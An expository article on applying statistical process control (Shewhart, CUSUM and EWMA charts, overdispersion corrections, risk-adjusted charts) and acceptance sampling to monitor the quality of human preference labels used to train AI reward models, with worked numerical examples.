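# Statistical process control and the quality of human feedback data

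## Human feedback data and the quality tools of manufacturing

Human feedback data are human judgments of model outputs, such as choices, ratings or corrections, that developers collect to train or evaluate an AI model. Many are preference pairs, which consist of a prompt, two candidate answers and a label showing which answer the annotator prefers. An annotator is anyone who supplies labels, whether a crowdworker, a contractor or an expert. Developers need thousands or millions of labels and cannot check each one by hand. Manufacturers have had the same problem with their products for a century. Their main solution is statistical process control (SPC), which monitors a repeated process over time to distinguish routine variation from changes that need investigation. They usually combine it with sampling inspection and root-cause analysis.

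### From one label to a trained model

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether chatbot users like answers that draw on stored facts about them, includes a typical preference pair. A user had a presentation due the next afternoon and asked when to set aside time to work on it. Answer A proposed two focused work blocks that day and a short final pass, with the main block at the user's best-focus time, which it did not specify. Answer B used the user's stored memories and put the first block at noon, because the user tends to be most productive then. The user chose "A much better" and gave no explanation.

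The instructions asked which answer this user would prefer to receive, and only the user can judge that. The label may therefore be correct even though B looks at least as helpful and a reviewer might well have picked it. It may also be a careless click, which would have left the same record.

In the usual pipeline, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes stage by stage, the developer first trains a language model to follow instructions. The preference pairs then go into training a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Nobody ever observes the "true" score of an answer, so the developer infers scores from choices, normally with the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

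$$P(A \succ B \mid q) = \sigma\big(R(q,A) - R(q,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(q,A) - R(q,B))}}$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, $R$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance.

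Training adjusts the scores so that the recorded choices become more probable. Suppose the reward model already scores A one point above B, which gives A a 0.73 probability of being chosen. A label for A widens the gap in proportion to 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, while a label for B narrows it in proportion to 0.73. If A is the better answer, one wrong label therefore changes the gap almost three times as much as one right label. Random errors across a large dataset mostly shrink the differences between scores. Systematic errors are worse because the reward model learns the bias. Lambert lists a preference for long answers among the biases that pass from annotators into finished models.

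In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and applies the same formula to the language model itself. The score is then how much more probable the model now makes an answer than it did before training. With either method, our user's choice ends up as a tiny adjustment to a very large number of parameters. That adjustment usually doesn't reflect whether the user chose "much better", because developers commonly reduce graded choices to A or B beforehand.

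Bad labels are hard to trace from the finished model. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, point out that a developer cannot judge an annotator by the model's performance, because training mixes data from many sources, human and AI. So most of the checking has to happen while the labels are coming in.

### What each tool decides

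A control chart plots a quality measure over time, with limits calculated from the process's past variation. People use it to decide whether the process has changed. NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, recommends looking for a cause when a point falls outside the limits or when points inside them form a suspicious pattern, such as 25 in a row above the centre line.

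Acceptance sampling means accepting or rejecting a batch based on the number of errors in a sample from it. The US military used it to test bullets in the Second World War, because testing every bullet would have left none to ship. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* warns that the method is meant for deciding what to do with a batch, not for estimating its quality.

Root-cause analysis is the search for why a failure occurred. It is the third step in the five-step cycle of Six Sigma, a widely used quality programme. EBSCO, a reference publisher, lists the steps as define, measure, analyse, improve and control.

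Suppose a vendor delivers 5,000 preference pairs a week. In week four, a control chart shows that annotators are disagreeing with one another more often than before. A reviewer checks 200 of that week's pairs, finds too many bad labels and sends the batch back. Root-cause analysis then traces the problem to a paragraph in the guidelines that somebody rewrote on Monday.

The logic of the control chart comes from Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories. In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, Shewhart (1931) asks the reader to write the letter *a* repeatedly and try to make every copy alike. Nobody can, but each person's copies vary within a characteristic range, and a reader can tell them from another person's. Shewhart calls a process "controlled" when past experience lets us predict, within limits, how it will vary in future. The remaining variation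 in such a process comes from "chance causes", which are too many and too small to track down. "Assignable causes" are those an investigator can find and remove.

Shewhart's monthly records for two kinds of telephone apparatus show why drawing the distinction requires calculation. For type A, 15 of 498 units failed inspection in May, or 3.0%, against a yearly average of about 1.1%, and that point fell outside the limits. Type B had a similar average and also had a month at 3.0%, with 3 failures among 99 units, but that point stayed within the limits because percentages from small samples vary more by chance. Anyone who reacted to the raw percentages would have investigated both months. Shewhart also credits the approach with reducing the average share of defects across about thirty mass-produced telephone items from 1.4% in 1923–24 to 0.8% in 1926, as engineers tracked down the causes of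 the outlying points.

Shewhart's earlier article *Quality Control Charts* already lists workers' psychological and physiological condition as a source of routine variation, along with humidity and worn machinery.

### Stable is not the same as good

W. Edwards Deming, the statistician who brought these methods to Japanese industry, gave the two kinds of cause the names most people now use and assigned responsibility for each. Deming (1971) writes in *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* that a special cause affects a specific worker or machine, and that the worker can correct it. A common cause is a fault of the system that affects every worker equally, such as poor light, poor instruction or unsuitable material, and only management can remove it.

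One of Deming's charts shows a week's output from 20 workers on the same operation. Every worker's share of defects lies within the control limits, around an average of 2%. The process is stable, so it will keep producing 2% defective until management changes something. In another case, one skilled worker stamped the figures onto dials for the output of 100 colleagues. The plant manager insisted that every dial she spoiled could have been a good one. But her weekly defects were in control, so urging her to take more care was pointless, and Deming advised the manager to redesign the operation. His later article *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* states the general rule that it is demoralizing and costly to point out a defective item to a worker who is in statistical control.

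Annotation has a fairly close parallel. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports an experiment in which the same annotators labelled three similar sets of preference pairs under different conditions. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved a reward model by 0.4 points. Notes on the task and guidelines for judging it raised the gain to 1.1 points, and search engines and AI assistants raised it to 3.2. The three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points beforehand, so the increase from 0.4 to 1.1 may be mostly noise, but the increase to 3.2 is too large for that. Because the annotators were the same throughout, the limit on their labels was a common cause, which retraining or dismissing individuals would not have removed.

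The gap between stable labels and good labels is even wider when a machine does the labelling. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), human annotators and a language model each scored the sections of 50 research papers twice. The top-scored section stayed the same for 74% of papers when humans did the scoring and 92% when the model did. The study warns against treating this repeatability as accuracy. The warning is sound, because an annotator who always picks the longer answer would be almost perfectly repeatable.

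### What the tools take for granted

A control chart needs a number that measures quality, a baseline period in which the process was stable, and groups of units similar enough to compare. In *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2023) place much of the work before live monitoring begins. This work includes choosing what to measure, testing the measuring system, and studying past data until normal variation is clear. They also want a written plan for what happens after a signal. Acceptance sampling doesn't require a stable process, but it does require a random sample from the batch and an inspector who judges items correctly. The need for correct judgments is easy to overlook, and Montgomery's textbook chapter *Lot-by-Lot Acceptance Sampling for Attributes* leaves inspector errors to an online supplement. Root-cause analysis requires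 agreement that a failure has occurred and records of the conditions around it.

| In the factory | In annotation | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, machine and instructions | Annotator, interface and guidelines | Good |
| Batch | A delivery of labels | Good |
| Measurable quality of a unit | Correctness of a label | Doubtful for preferences |
| Stable baseline | Past record of an annotator or team | Doubtful on short projects |
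| Comparable units | Preference pairs | Doubtful when difficulty varies |
| Inspector | Reviewer, or an answer key | Doubtful for preferences |

Correctness raises the same problem as the presentation example. *Users as Annotators* (2025) observes that true labels for preference data often don't exist, and Lambert notes that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative shown, so both may be wrong. In some tasks, though, a preference label can be plainly mistaken, as when it favours a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem over the right one. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) argue in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* that even in ambiguous tasks, it is often much easier to recognise a wrong label than to name the single right one.

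The short schedule of data collection makes a baseline hard to establish. In the contract Lambert describes as typical, data arrive weekly for about six weeks. The first weeks serve for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches, so the project may be half over before the data are stable. The answers being compared also change, because developers want comparisons between answers from their latest model. Preferences may change as well. Lambert's lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* lists drift during and after labelling among their known problems, along with sensitivity to context and framing.

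Pairs also differ far more than machine parts do. Choosing between a correct answer and a nonsensical one takes seconds, but a careful person may be unable to decide between two competent answers. If one week brings more of these close pairs, annotators will disagree more even though the annotators themselves haven't changed. Manufacturers have a similar problem because their output depends on raw material, and Zwetsloot and colleagues advise checking whether a chart must allow for the quality of the inputs.

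*HPSv3* (2025), a project that collected choices between AI-generated images, shows how loosely the inspector's role can be interpreted. Twenty professional artists judged 600 image pairs and reached 80% convergence, and prospective annotators then had to match the resulting answers on at least 16 of 20 pairs. If the 80% means that a typical artist matched the final answer on four pairs in five, a typical artist would fail this test about 37% of the time. The project set no fixed acceptance standard for the main dataset, reasoning that preference is subjective. Instead, it had 9 to 19 annotators judge each pair and trained on the pairs where they clearly agreed.

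### Four ways to measure labels

A gold question is an item with a pre-agreed answer, mixed into ordinary work to check an annotator. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which gathered preferences over 64,390 pairs of videos, made 5% of the items hidden checks and discarded the data of anyone who failed them. Liu and colleagues derive two requirements for a good gold question: its answer must be highly certain, and it must look like the ordinary items. These requirements conflict for preferences, because pairs with near-certain answers tend to be easy. Gold questions are therefore better at detecting inattention than poor judgment on close calls.

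The agreement rate is the share of items on which two independent labels match. It needs no answer key. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators who judged the same 300 preference samples agreed on nearly 80% of them. Some matches happen by luck, however, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate that chance alone would produce. Take two annotators who agree on 80 of 100 pairs. If each chooses A half the time, chance gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. If each chooses A 80% of the time, chance gives 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and kappa drops to 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38.

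Klie and colleagues strongly discourage using the raw agreement rate because it doesn't correct for chance agreement. This matters less than usual for preference pairs. When the interface shuffles the order of the answers, each annotator picks A about half the time, and with only two options kappa is then twice the agreement rate minus one. The correction matters more when one label dominates, for instance if A always stands for the newer model. Neither figure can show that the labels are good, because two annotators may share a bias, and a low figure may reflect honest differences of taste.

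Self-consistency is the share of repeated items on which an annotator gives the same label both times. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* brought ten of its participants back after three days and showed them the same pairs with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The figure was 74% where the first choice had been "much better" and 59% where it had been "slightly better", though the latter covers 29 comparisons and is hard to distinguish from chance. In a rough, simple two-way model where a person gives their usual answer with probability $p$, two tries match with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 0.68 when $p$ is 0.8. One label in five would then go against the annotator's usual preference.

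These measures can give different results within a single project. Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated the similarity of pairs of AI answers on a five-point scale. On hidden items whose two answers were identical, 46 of 48 ratings were the expected maximum, so the annotators were paying attention. But when the same people rated ordinary pairs a second time, they gave exactly the same overall similarity rating in only 16 of 24 cases, although most changes were small.

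Label-noise methods in machine learning estimate, remove, correct or tolerate wrong labels, usually after the labels have been collected. They work on the dataset or the training procedure, whereas manufacturing's quality tools would act on the people, instructions and conditions that produced the labels.

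## How control charts would work on a stream of labels

The agreement rate is the easiest of the four measures to chart, because a team can compute it every week without an answer key. Suppose two annotators independently label the same 200 preference pairs from each weekly batch, and their labels usually match on 75% of them. The arithmetic for charting this rate also works for any other proportion, such as the share of gold questions an annotator gets right.

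### Setting the limits

Quality engineers use control charts in two phases. In Phase I, they study past data to learn how the process varies when nothing unusual is happening. In Phase II, they compare new data with that baseline.

Whoever sets up the chart first has to decide which items go into each plotted point. *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I*, a chapter of an online textbook, advises grouping items so that only routine variation occurs within a group and any real change falls between groups. For labels, a sensible group is one week's pairs of one type, labelled by one team under one version of the guidelines. If the guidelines change on a Wednesday, a Monday-to-Friday batch mixes both versions and dilutes the effect of the change. The 200 pairs should also be chosen at random from the batch, and annotators shouldn't know which pairs a colleague will label too.

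The centre line is $\bar p$, the total number of matches in the baseline divided by the total number of double-labelled pairs. With $n$ pairs in a batch, the control limits are:

$$\bar p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}}$$

The square root is the standard deviation, or sigma, that a batch's rate would have if every pair were an independent draw with the same chance of a match. With $\bar p$ = 0.75 and $n$ = 200, sigma is 0.031 and the limits are about 0.66 and 0.84. A week would signal if it had 131 or fewer matches, or 169 or more. The high counts are also worth investigating because the annotators may have started to confer.

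If batch rates follow a normal distribution, a stable process produces a point outside three-sigma limits 0.27% of the time. The average run length, meaning the expected number of points before a signal, is then 1/0.0027, or about 370 batches. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* points out that Shewhart originally justified three-sigma limits with Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees only that, for any distribution, no more than about 11% of points fall outside them. The figure of 370 is therefore an approximation that depends on batch rates being close to normal.

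Baseline data usually contain some special causes. Engineers compute provisional limits, investigate the points outside them, remove the ones they can explain and prevent, and compute the limits again. The textbook chapter uses the example of a factory that made cardboard cans for frozen orange juice, where inspectors took 30 samples of 50 cans, one every half hour. Two samples had too many defective cans. Engineers traced one to a temporary, inexperienced operator and the other to a new batch of cardboard. Without these two samples, an average of 21.5% of cans were defective, and the limits were 4% and 39%. The process was now more or less stable, but the defect rate was far too high. Engineers adjusted the machine, and the defect rate settled at about 11%, which the chapter still considers unacceptable. In an annotation team, the equivalents of the inexperienced operator and the new cardboard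 might be a group of new recruits and a new source of prompts.

The chapter recommends at least 25 groups for a baseline. At one batch a week, that takes almost half a year, while the typical contract Lambert describes lasts about six weeks. A baseline of three weekly batches of 200 pairs each would estimate the agreement rate with a standard error of 0.018. If the estimate were one standard error too high, at 0.768 instead of 0.75, the lower limit would be 0.68 instead of 0.66. A stable team would then trigger a false alarm about once in 100 batches rather than once in 370.

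"Self-starting" charts don't need a long baseline. They begin after a few points and update their limits after every point that doesn't signal. Zwetsloot and colleagues are wary of them because the charts require strong assumptions that can be impossible to verify, and their performance depends on the first few estimates. A vendor that keeps the same annotators and type of task across several contracts could probably do better by taking the baseline from earlier projects.

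### A fall from 0.75 to 0.70

Suppose the true agreement rate drops to 0.70 and stays there. For two-option labels, where chance agreement is about 50%, this removes a fifth of the agreement above chance. The lower limit of 0.658 is about 1.3 sigma below the new average, so roughly one batch in ten will fall below it. The average run length is then about ten batches, or ten weeks.

The actual delay varies a lot, because the chance of a signal is one in ten every week, regardless of what came before. There is a 41% chance of a signal within five weeks and a 12% chance that it takes more than 20. If agreement fell on the first day of a six-week contract, the chart would more likely than not fail to signal before the contract ended.

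Larger samples make the chart more sensitive. With 675 double-labelled pairs a week, the lower limit would be 0.70, and the chart would have an even chance of signalling on each batch after the fall. But the vendor would have to pay for 475 more second labels every week. A sample can also be too large. With 20,000 pairs, the limits would be 0.741 and 0.759, and the chart would often signal for changes of one percentage point, which may not matter. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend deciding which shifts have practical importance and widening the limits if the chart is too sensitive.

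### Charts with a memory

The chart described so far compares each batch with the limits without using earlier batches. One remedy is to add rules, such as treating seven consecutive points below the centre line as a signal. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, another chapter of the same textbook, warns that such rules greatly shorten the time between false alarms. It recommends charts that carry information forward from earlier points.

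The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up deviations from the baseline. Let $y_i$ be the deviation of batch $i$ in sigmas, so that here $y_i = (p_i - 0.75)/0.031$, where $p_i$ is the batch's agreement rate. The chart keeps one sum for rises and one for falls:

$$C_i^+ = \max(0,\; C_{i-1}^+ + y_i - k), \qquad C_i^- = \max(0,\; C_{i-1}^- - y_i - k)$$

Both sums start at zero, and the chart signals when either exceeds a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ keeps small random deviations from piling up. Engineers usually set it to half the shift they want to detect quickly, and $k$ = 0.5 with $h$ = 5 is a common choice.

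If every batch after the fall had an agreement rate of exactly 0.70, the first chart would never signal, because 0.70 is inside its limits. On the CUSUM, each batch would be 1.63 sigma below the baseline and would add 1.63 − 0.5 = 1.13 to the sum for falls. The sum would be 1.13, 2.27, 3.40, 4.53 and then 5.67, passing 5 at the fifth batch.

Real batches scatter around 0.70, but the average delay is about the same. *XCHART Statement*, a manual page for the statistical software SAS, lists an average run length of 5.75 points for a shift of 1.5 sigma and 4.01 for a shift of 2 sigma. A shift of 1.63 sigma should therefore take a little over five batches to detect, about half as long as on the first chart. The CUSUM also has fewer false alarms, averaging one every 465 batches. Counting back to the last batch at which the sum was zero gives a rough idea of when the trouble began.

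An exponentially weighted moving average chart, or EWMA, plots a running average that gives recent batches more weight:

$$z_i = \lambda p_i + (1-\lambda) z_{i-1}$$

The average starts at the baseline rate $\bar p$. With $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of one batch's rate, its limits are:

$$\bar p \pm L\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}\left[1-(1-\lambda)^{2i}\right]}$$

With $\lambda$ = 0.2 and $L$ = 2.938, the limits settle at 0.72 and 0.78. If every batch had an agreement rate of 0.70, the average would fall to 0.740, 0.732, 0.726, 0.7205 and 0.716, crossing the lower limit at the fifth batch, as the CUSUM would. The choice between the two is mostly a matter of taste, though a manager may find a smoothed agreement rate easier to read than a sum of standardised deviations.

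The next table applies the textbook's average run lengths to the example. They assume normally distributed rates and a constant sigma.

| True agreement rate | Shift in sigmas | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 0 | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.735 | 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 0.719 | 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 0.689 | 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 0.658 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The three-sigma chart detects a sudden collapse slightly faster than a CUSUM does, so engineers often run the two together. They may also start the CUSUM at $h/2$ after fixing a problem, in case the fix didn't work. This "head start" cuts the average delay for a one-sigma shift from 10.4 points to 6.4, while the average time between false alarms falls only slightly, from 465 points to 430. An annotation team could use a head start after retraining people or rewriting the guidelines.

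A CUSUM also works with small counts. Engineers at Motorola tested bonded wires in samples of 16, pulling each wire until it broke and counting one worrying type of break. A CUSUM of these counts signalled at the 10th sample, and a conventional count chart signalled at the 14th. With the head start, the CUSUM would have signalled at the 8th. A sample of 16 is close to what one annotator might supply in a week of double-labelling.

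### One chart or five hundred

A pooled chart covers the whole team, but a chart can also cover a single type of task or a single annotator. To see how much the choice matters, suppose a team of 20 shares the 200 weekly pairs equally. Each pair has two annotators, so each annotator labels 20 pairs a week.

If one annotator starts clicking at random, the agreement rate on that person's 20 pairs will drop to 0.50, but the pooled rate will fall only from 0.75 to 0.725. A three-sigma chart of the pooled rate would take about 59 weeks to signal. The lower limit on the annotator's own chart is much farther from 0.75, at 0.46, but random clicking would put the rate below it in 41% of weeks, so that chart would signal after two and a half weeks on average.

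Suppose instead that everyone's agreement falls to 0.70, perhaps because of a confusing new guideline. The pooled chart still takes about ten weeks to detect the drop, but each annotator's chart takes about 58, because a sample of 20 is too small to reliably distinguish 0.70 from 0.75. The team therefore needs both kinds of chart, and probably one for each major task, since a change in how people judge coding answers could go unnoticed in a pool of mostly creative writing.

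Another weakness of individual agreement charts is that each annotator's rate also depends on their partner. If the same two annotators always share items, a change in the rate doesn't show which of them changed. Rotating partners mostly solves this.

Charting many annotators produces many false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.27% per point, 500 perfectly stable annotators charted weekly would produce an average of 500 × 0.0027 = 1.35 false alarms a week, or about 70 a year. At least one would occur in nearly three weeks out of four. Schafer, Coverdale and colleagues (2011) note in *Quality Control Charts in Large-Scale Assessment Programs* that every plotted point is in effect a hypothesis test, so charting 500 people means running 500 tests each week. If a supervisor treats each signal as proof of bad work, many of the resulting conversations will be the kind that Deming called demoralizing.

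Widening the limits to 3.89 sigma would reduce the false alarms from all 500 charts to about one every 20 weeks. But even with 200 double-labelled pairs a week, a fall in an annotator's rate from 0.75 to 0.70 would then go unnoticed for about 60 weeks on average instead of ten.

A less drastic option is to control the share of signals that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the charts by how unlikely each result would be if the process were stable, then sets the cut-off so that false alarms should make up no more than a chosen share of the signals, say 10%. *Dynamic early identification of hip replacement implants with high revision rates* combined this procedure with CUSUM-type charts for many implant components in UK data from 2004 to 2012. The method identified three poorly performing brands of hip cup, and two combinations of cup and head, before the national registry identified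 them as outliers. For annotators, this seems a better default than 500 separate three-sigma charts, especially if a signal leads first to a review of some of that annotator's labels.

### Annotators with too few items

Some annotators label too little for any control chart to work. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, found the same problem with small hospitals in Bavaria. They simulated an indicator with a normal failure rate of 1.25% in hospitals with seven relevant patients a year. A hospital performing normally would have no failures in 92% of years, and one with doubled odds of failure would have none in 84%, so the two would have identical records in most years.

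Their method for setting limits suits short projects, because it doesn't rely on long-run averages. They simulate many runs of a stable process, each as long as the real monitoring period, and record the highest CUSUM value in each run. To get a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole period, they set the threshold at the level that only 5% of the runs exceed. An annotation team could do this for an annotator with 120 pairs in a six-week project.

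In real data on three indicators, 34 of 261 charts signalled during the year. With a 5% false-alarm probability for each chart, about 13 would have signalled even if every hospital had been stable, so many of the 34 signals may be false. The limits also depended on how many cases a hospital had. The chart for a large hospital with failures in a third of its cases did not signal, while the chart for a medium-sized one with 29% did. Annotators could fairly object to a similar outcome if their pay depended on it.

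Hubig and colleagues suggest combining several years of data for small hospitals and investigating serious failures individually. For annotators, the equivalent is to plot a point after every 50 or 100 double-labelled pairs, however long that takes, or to chart people in groups, such as everyone who joined in the same month. Someone who labels 30 pairs and leaves will never have a useful chart, so it makes more sense to check a sample of their work directly.

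### What breaks the simple limits

The formula for the limits assumes that every pair has the same chance of a match and that the results are independent. Neither is true of preference pairs, though violating these assumptions doesn't always cause problems.

Control charts can mislead when some pairs are harder to label than others. Suppose annotators agree on 95% of easy pairs and 55% of hard ones, and every batch contains 100 of each. The average agreement rate is still 0.75, but sigma is 0.027 instead of the 0.031 the formula gives, so the limits are slightly too wide. The mix may also change, for example when developers switch to newer models. If hard pairs rise from 50% to 62.5% of the batch, the agreement rate falls to 0.70, and the chart looks the same as it would if annotators had become less careful.

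Dependence between labels makes the limits too narrow. A tired annotator may label 30 pairs badly in a row, or a batch may include several pairs built from the same prompt. In either case 200 pairs amount to fewer than 200 separate pieces of evidence. In the proceedings of a 2016 workshop on quality control, Weiß, in *XIIth International Workshop on Intelligent Statistical Quality Control 2016* (2016), gives a formula for yes-or-no outcomes in which each one depends on the one before. If successive outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of a large batch's rate grows by a factor of about:

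$$\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

A correlation of 0.2 gives a factor of 1.5. The 200 pairs then carry as much information as 133 independent ones, and the ordinary limits produce a false alarm about once in 70 batches.

Shifting difficulty and dependence both make batch rates vary more than the formula predicts, which is called overdispersion or extra-binomial variation. It is common where people do the work and the cases differ. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'*, a study of Dutch intensive-care units, found more variation between units than its basic model allowed for in every year from 2013 to 2023, and widened its outer limits to account for it. The problem is worst for large batches, because the binomial variation shrinks as the batch grows while the extra variation may not.

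### Repairing the limits

The simplest repair is to measure how much the batches really vary. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* sets out the usual method. For each baseline batch, compute how many sigmas its rate lies from $\bar p$. Then average the absolute differences between successive batches and divide by 1.128. The result, $\sigma_z$, should be near 1 if the binomial formula is right, and the new limits are:

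$$\bar p \pm 3\,\sigma_z\sqrt{\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}}$$

It makes sense to check for overdispersion before switching to Laney's chart. *Closing the Fluid Gap*, a project on intravenous fluids in community hospitals, switched only after finding that the ratio of observed to expected variation was too high to attribute to chance.

If $\sigma_z$ is 1.5 in the running example, the limits widen to 0.61 and 0.89. The old limits would have produced a false alarm about once every 22 batches, even with a stable process. The wider limits return the false-alarm rate to normal, but detecting the fall to 0.70 then takes about 28 batches instead of ten, which was never achievable with data this variable.

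Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed (2026), in *The I′-chart*, describe a version that also handles averages, such as a mean rating on a five-point scale. It too estimates variation from successive points, and it adjusts the limits to the size of each batch. In their data from a children's diabetes clinic, the average blood-sugar measure for April 2020 appeared to be a special cause. But Covid restrictions had sharply reduced the number of patients that month, and the point was within the limits once they allowed for this. For proportions, the chart gave the same limits as Laney's. Their evaluation is preliminary and tested only one kind of special cause.

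Both methods become less reliable with fewer than about 20 to 25 baseline points, so short contracts are again a problem. They can also hide real problems. If poor training made quality swing widely during the baseline, $\sigma_z$ will be large and similar swings will fall within the new limits. Wider limits are appropriate for variation that the team has investigated and decided to accept.

Stratified charts instead address the cause of the variation by using separate charts for easy and hard pairs, or one for each task. In the earlier example, the charts would stay centred at 0.95 for easy pairs and 0.55 for hard pairs even if the share of hard pairs rose. But each chart has fewer pairs, so its limits are wider. With 100 hard pairs a week, the limits on the hard-pair chart would be 0.40 and 0.70. Adding charts also produces more false alarms, and the team has to sort the pairs without looking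 at whether the annotators agreed.

A chart adjusted for expected difficulty avoids splitting the data. Surgeons have used such charts for years, because a death after a risky operation is weaker evidence of poor surgery than a death after a routine one. In the simplest version, which *Nomogram Prediction of Anastomotic Leakage and Determination of an Effective Surgical Strategy* applied to bowel surgery, the line rises by one minus the predicted risk after each failure and falls by the predicted risk after each success. If a model predicts a 5% chance of disagreement on an easy pair, a disagreement adds 0.95. On a hard pair with a 45% chance, a disagreement adds 0.55.

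The more powerful version is a risk-adjusted CUSUM, and Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, gives the formula. Translated to labels, let $d_i$ be the expected probability of disagreement on pair $i$, and let $x_i$ be 1 if the annotators disagree and 0 if they agree. $Q$ is the increase in the odds of disagreement that the team wants to detect. Each pair then adds:

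$$W_i = x_i \log Q - \log(1 - d_i + Q d_i)$$

As before, the sum can't go below zero. A rise in disagreement from 25% to 30% corresponds to $Q$ = 1.29. A disagreement then adds 0.24 on the easy pair and 0.13 on the hard one. An agreement subtracts 0.01 on the easy pair, where agreement was expected, and 0.12 on the hard one.

This chart needs a good prediction of difficulty for every pair. In Wittenberg's example, a hospital's records of 2,218 heart operations supplied the baseline, and an established score summarised each patient's risk. Preference data have no such score, but a reward model could provide one through the Bradley–Terry formula. If the formula gives every annotator a 0.73 probability of choosing A, two independent annotators should disagree on 39% of such pairs. If the probability is 0.88, they should disagree on 21%. The reward model must be trained on earlier data, though.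 If the team keeps refitting it on the labels under test, its predictions will come to include any extra disagreement, and the chart will miss the change it was meant to detect.

Wittenberg calculated false-alarm rates for more than 100,000 scenarios and found that a change in the mix of patients could almost double the expected number of false alarms, even on a risk-adjusted chart. So when a new model or a new set of prompts substantially changes the mix of pairs, the team should simulate the chart's threshold again with the new mix.

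## Sampling inspection of annotation batches

A control chart can show that a team's labelling has changed, but a developer who has received 5,000 preference pairs also has to decide whether to train on them. The reviewer in the earlier vendor example sent a batch back after finding too many bad labels among 200. A sampling plan specifies in advance how many labels to check and how many bad ones are enough to reject the batch. The arithmetic assumes that the reviewer never misses an error and that each label is either right or wrong, so it suits factual comparisons better than questions on which competent experts disagree.

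### Two error rates and two risks

The developer first chooses four numbers. A batch should nearly always pass at the acceptable error rate, $p_a$, and nearly always fail at the unacceptable error rate, $p_r$. The other two numbers are the risks of a wrong decision. Manufacturers call the chance of rejecting a batch at $p_a$ the producer's risk, $\alpha$, and the chance of accepting a batch at $p_r$ the consumer's risk, $\beta$. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, gives 5% for $\alpha$ and 10% for $\beta$ as the standard values.

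In a single plan, the reviewer checks $n$ labels chosen at random and accepts the batch if the number of errors, $X$, is no more than $c$. The plan has to satisfy two inequalities:

$$P(X \le c;\; p_a, n) \ge 1-\alpha, \qquad P(X \le c;\; p_r, n) \le \beta$$

The first protects the vendor and the second protects the developer. If the batch is much larger than the sample, the binomial formula gives the probability of acceptance at any error rate $p$:

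$$P(X \le c;\; p, n) = \sum_{d=0}^{c} \binom{n}{d} p^d (1-p)^{n-d}$$

Suppose the developer will accept batches with 1% errors but not 5%, and uses the standard risks. A plan that allows no errors in the sample is the easiest to work out, because the formula reduces to $(1-p)^n$. With a sample of 45 items, a batch with 5% errors passes with probability 0.95⁴⁵, or 0.099, just under the 10% limit. But a batch with 1% errors passes with probability 0.99⁴⁵, or 0.64, so the plan would reject 36% of the vendor's batches with 1% errors. A sample of five would reduce that to 5%, but it would pass 77% of the batches with 5% errors.

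The way out is to allow some errors in a larger sample. The next table repeats the calculation for up to three errors.

| Errors allowed | Fewest items that keep $\beta$ within 10% | Most items that keep $\alpha$ within 5% | Good batches rejected with the fewest items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 5 | 36% |
| 1 | 77 | 35 | 18% |
| 2 | 105 | 82 | 9% |
| 3 | 132 | 137 | 4% |

With three errors allowed, any sample of 132 to 137 items satisfies both inequalities, so the smallest sufficient sample is 132. A larger sample better distinguishes good batches from bad ones because the gap between their expected error counts grows faster than the random variation in those counts. In a sample of 45 items, a good batch has 0.45 errors on average and a bad one has 2.25. In a sample of 132, the averages are 1.3 and 6.6.

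The required sample size depends heavily on how far apart the two error rates are. In the textbook's example of a batch of 500, with $\beta$ relaxed to 20%, a plan needs 51 items to distinguish a 5% error rate from a 15% one, but 226 to distinguish 5% from 8%.

### The operating characteristic curve

The two inequalities control the plan's behaviour at only two error rates. The operating characteristic curve shows the probability that the plan accepts a batch for every possible true error rate. The table gives points on three such curves. The figures for the 52-item plan come from NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*.

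| True error rate | 45 items, no errors allowed | 52 items, three allowed | 132 items, three allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 64% | 99.8% | 96% |
| 2% | 40% | 98% | 73% |
| 3% | 25% | 93% | 44% |
| 5% | 10% | 74% | 10% |
| 7% | 4% | 50% | 2% |

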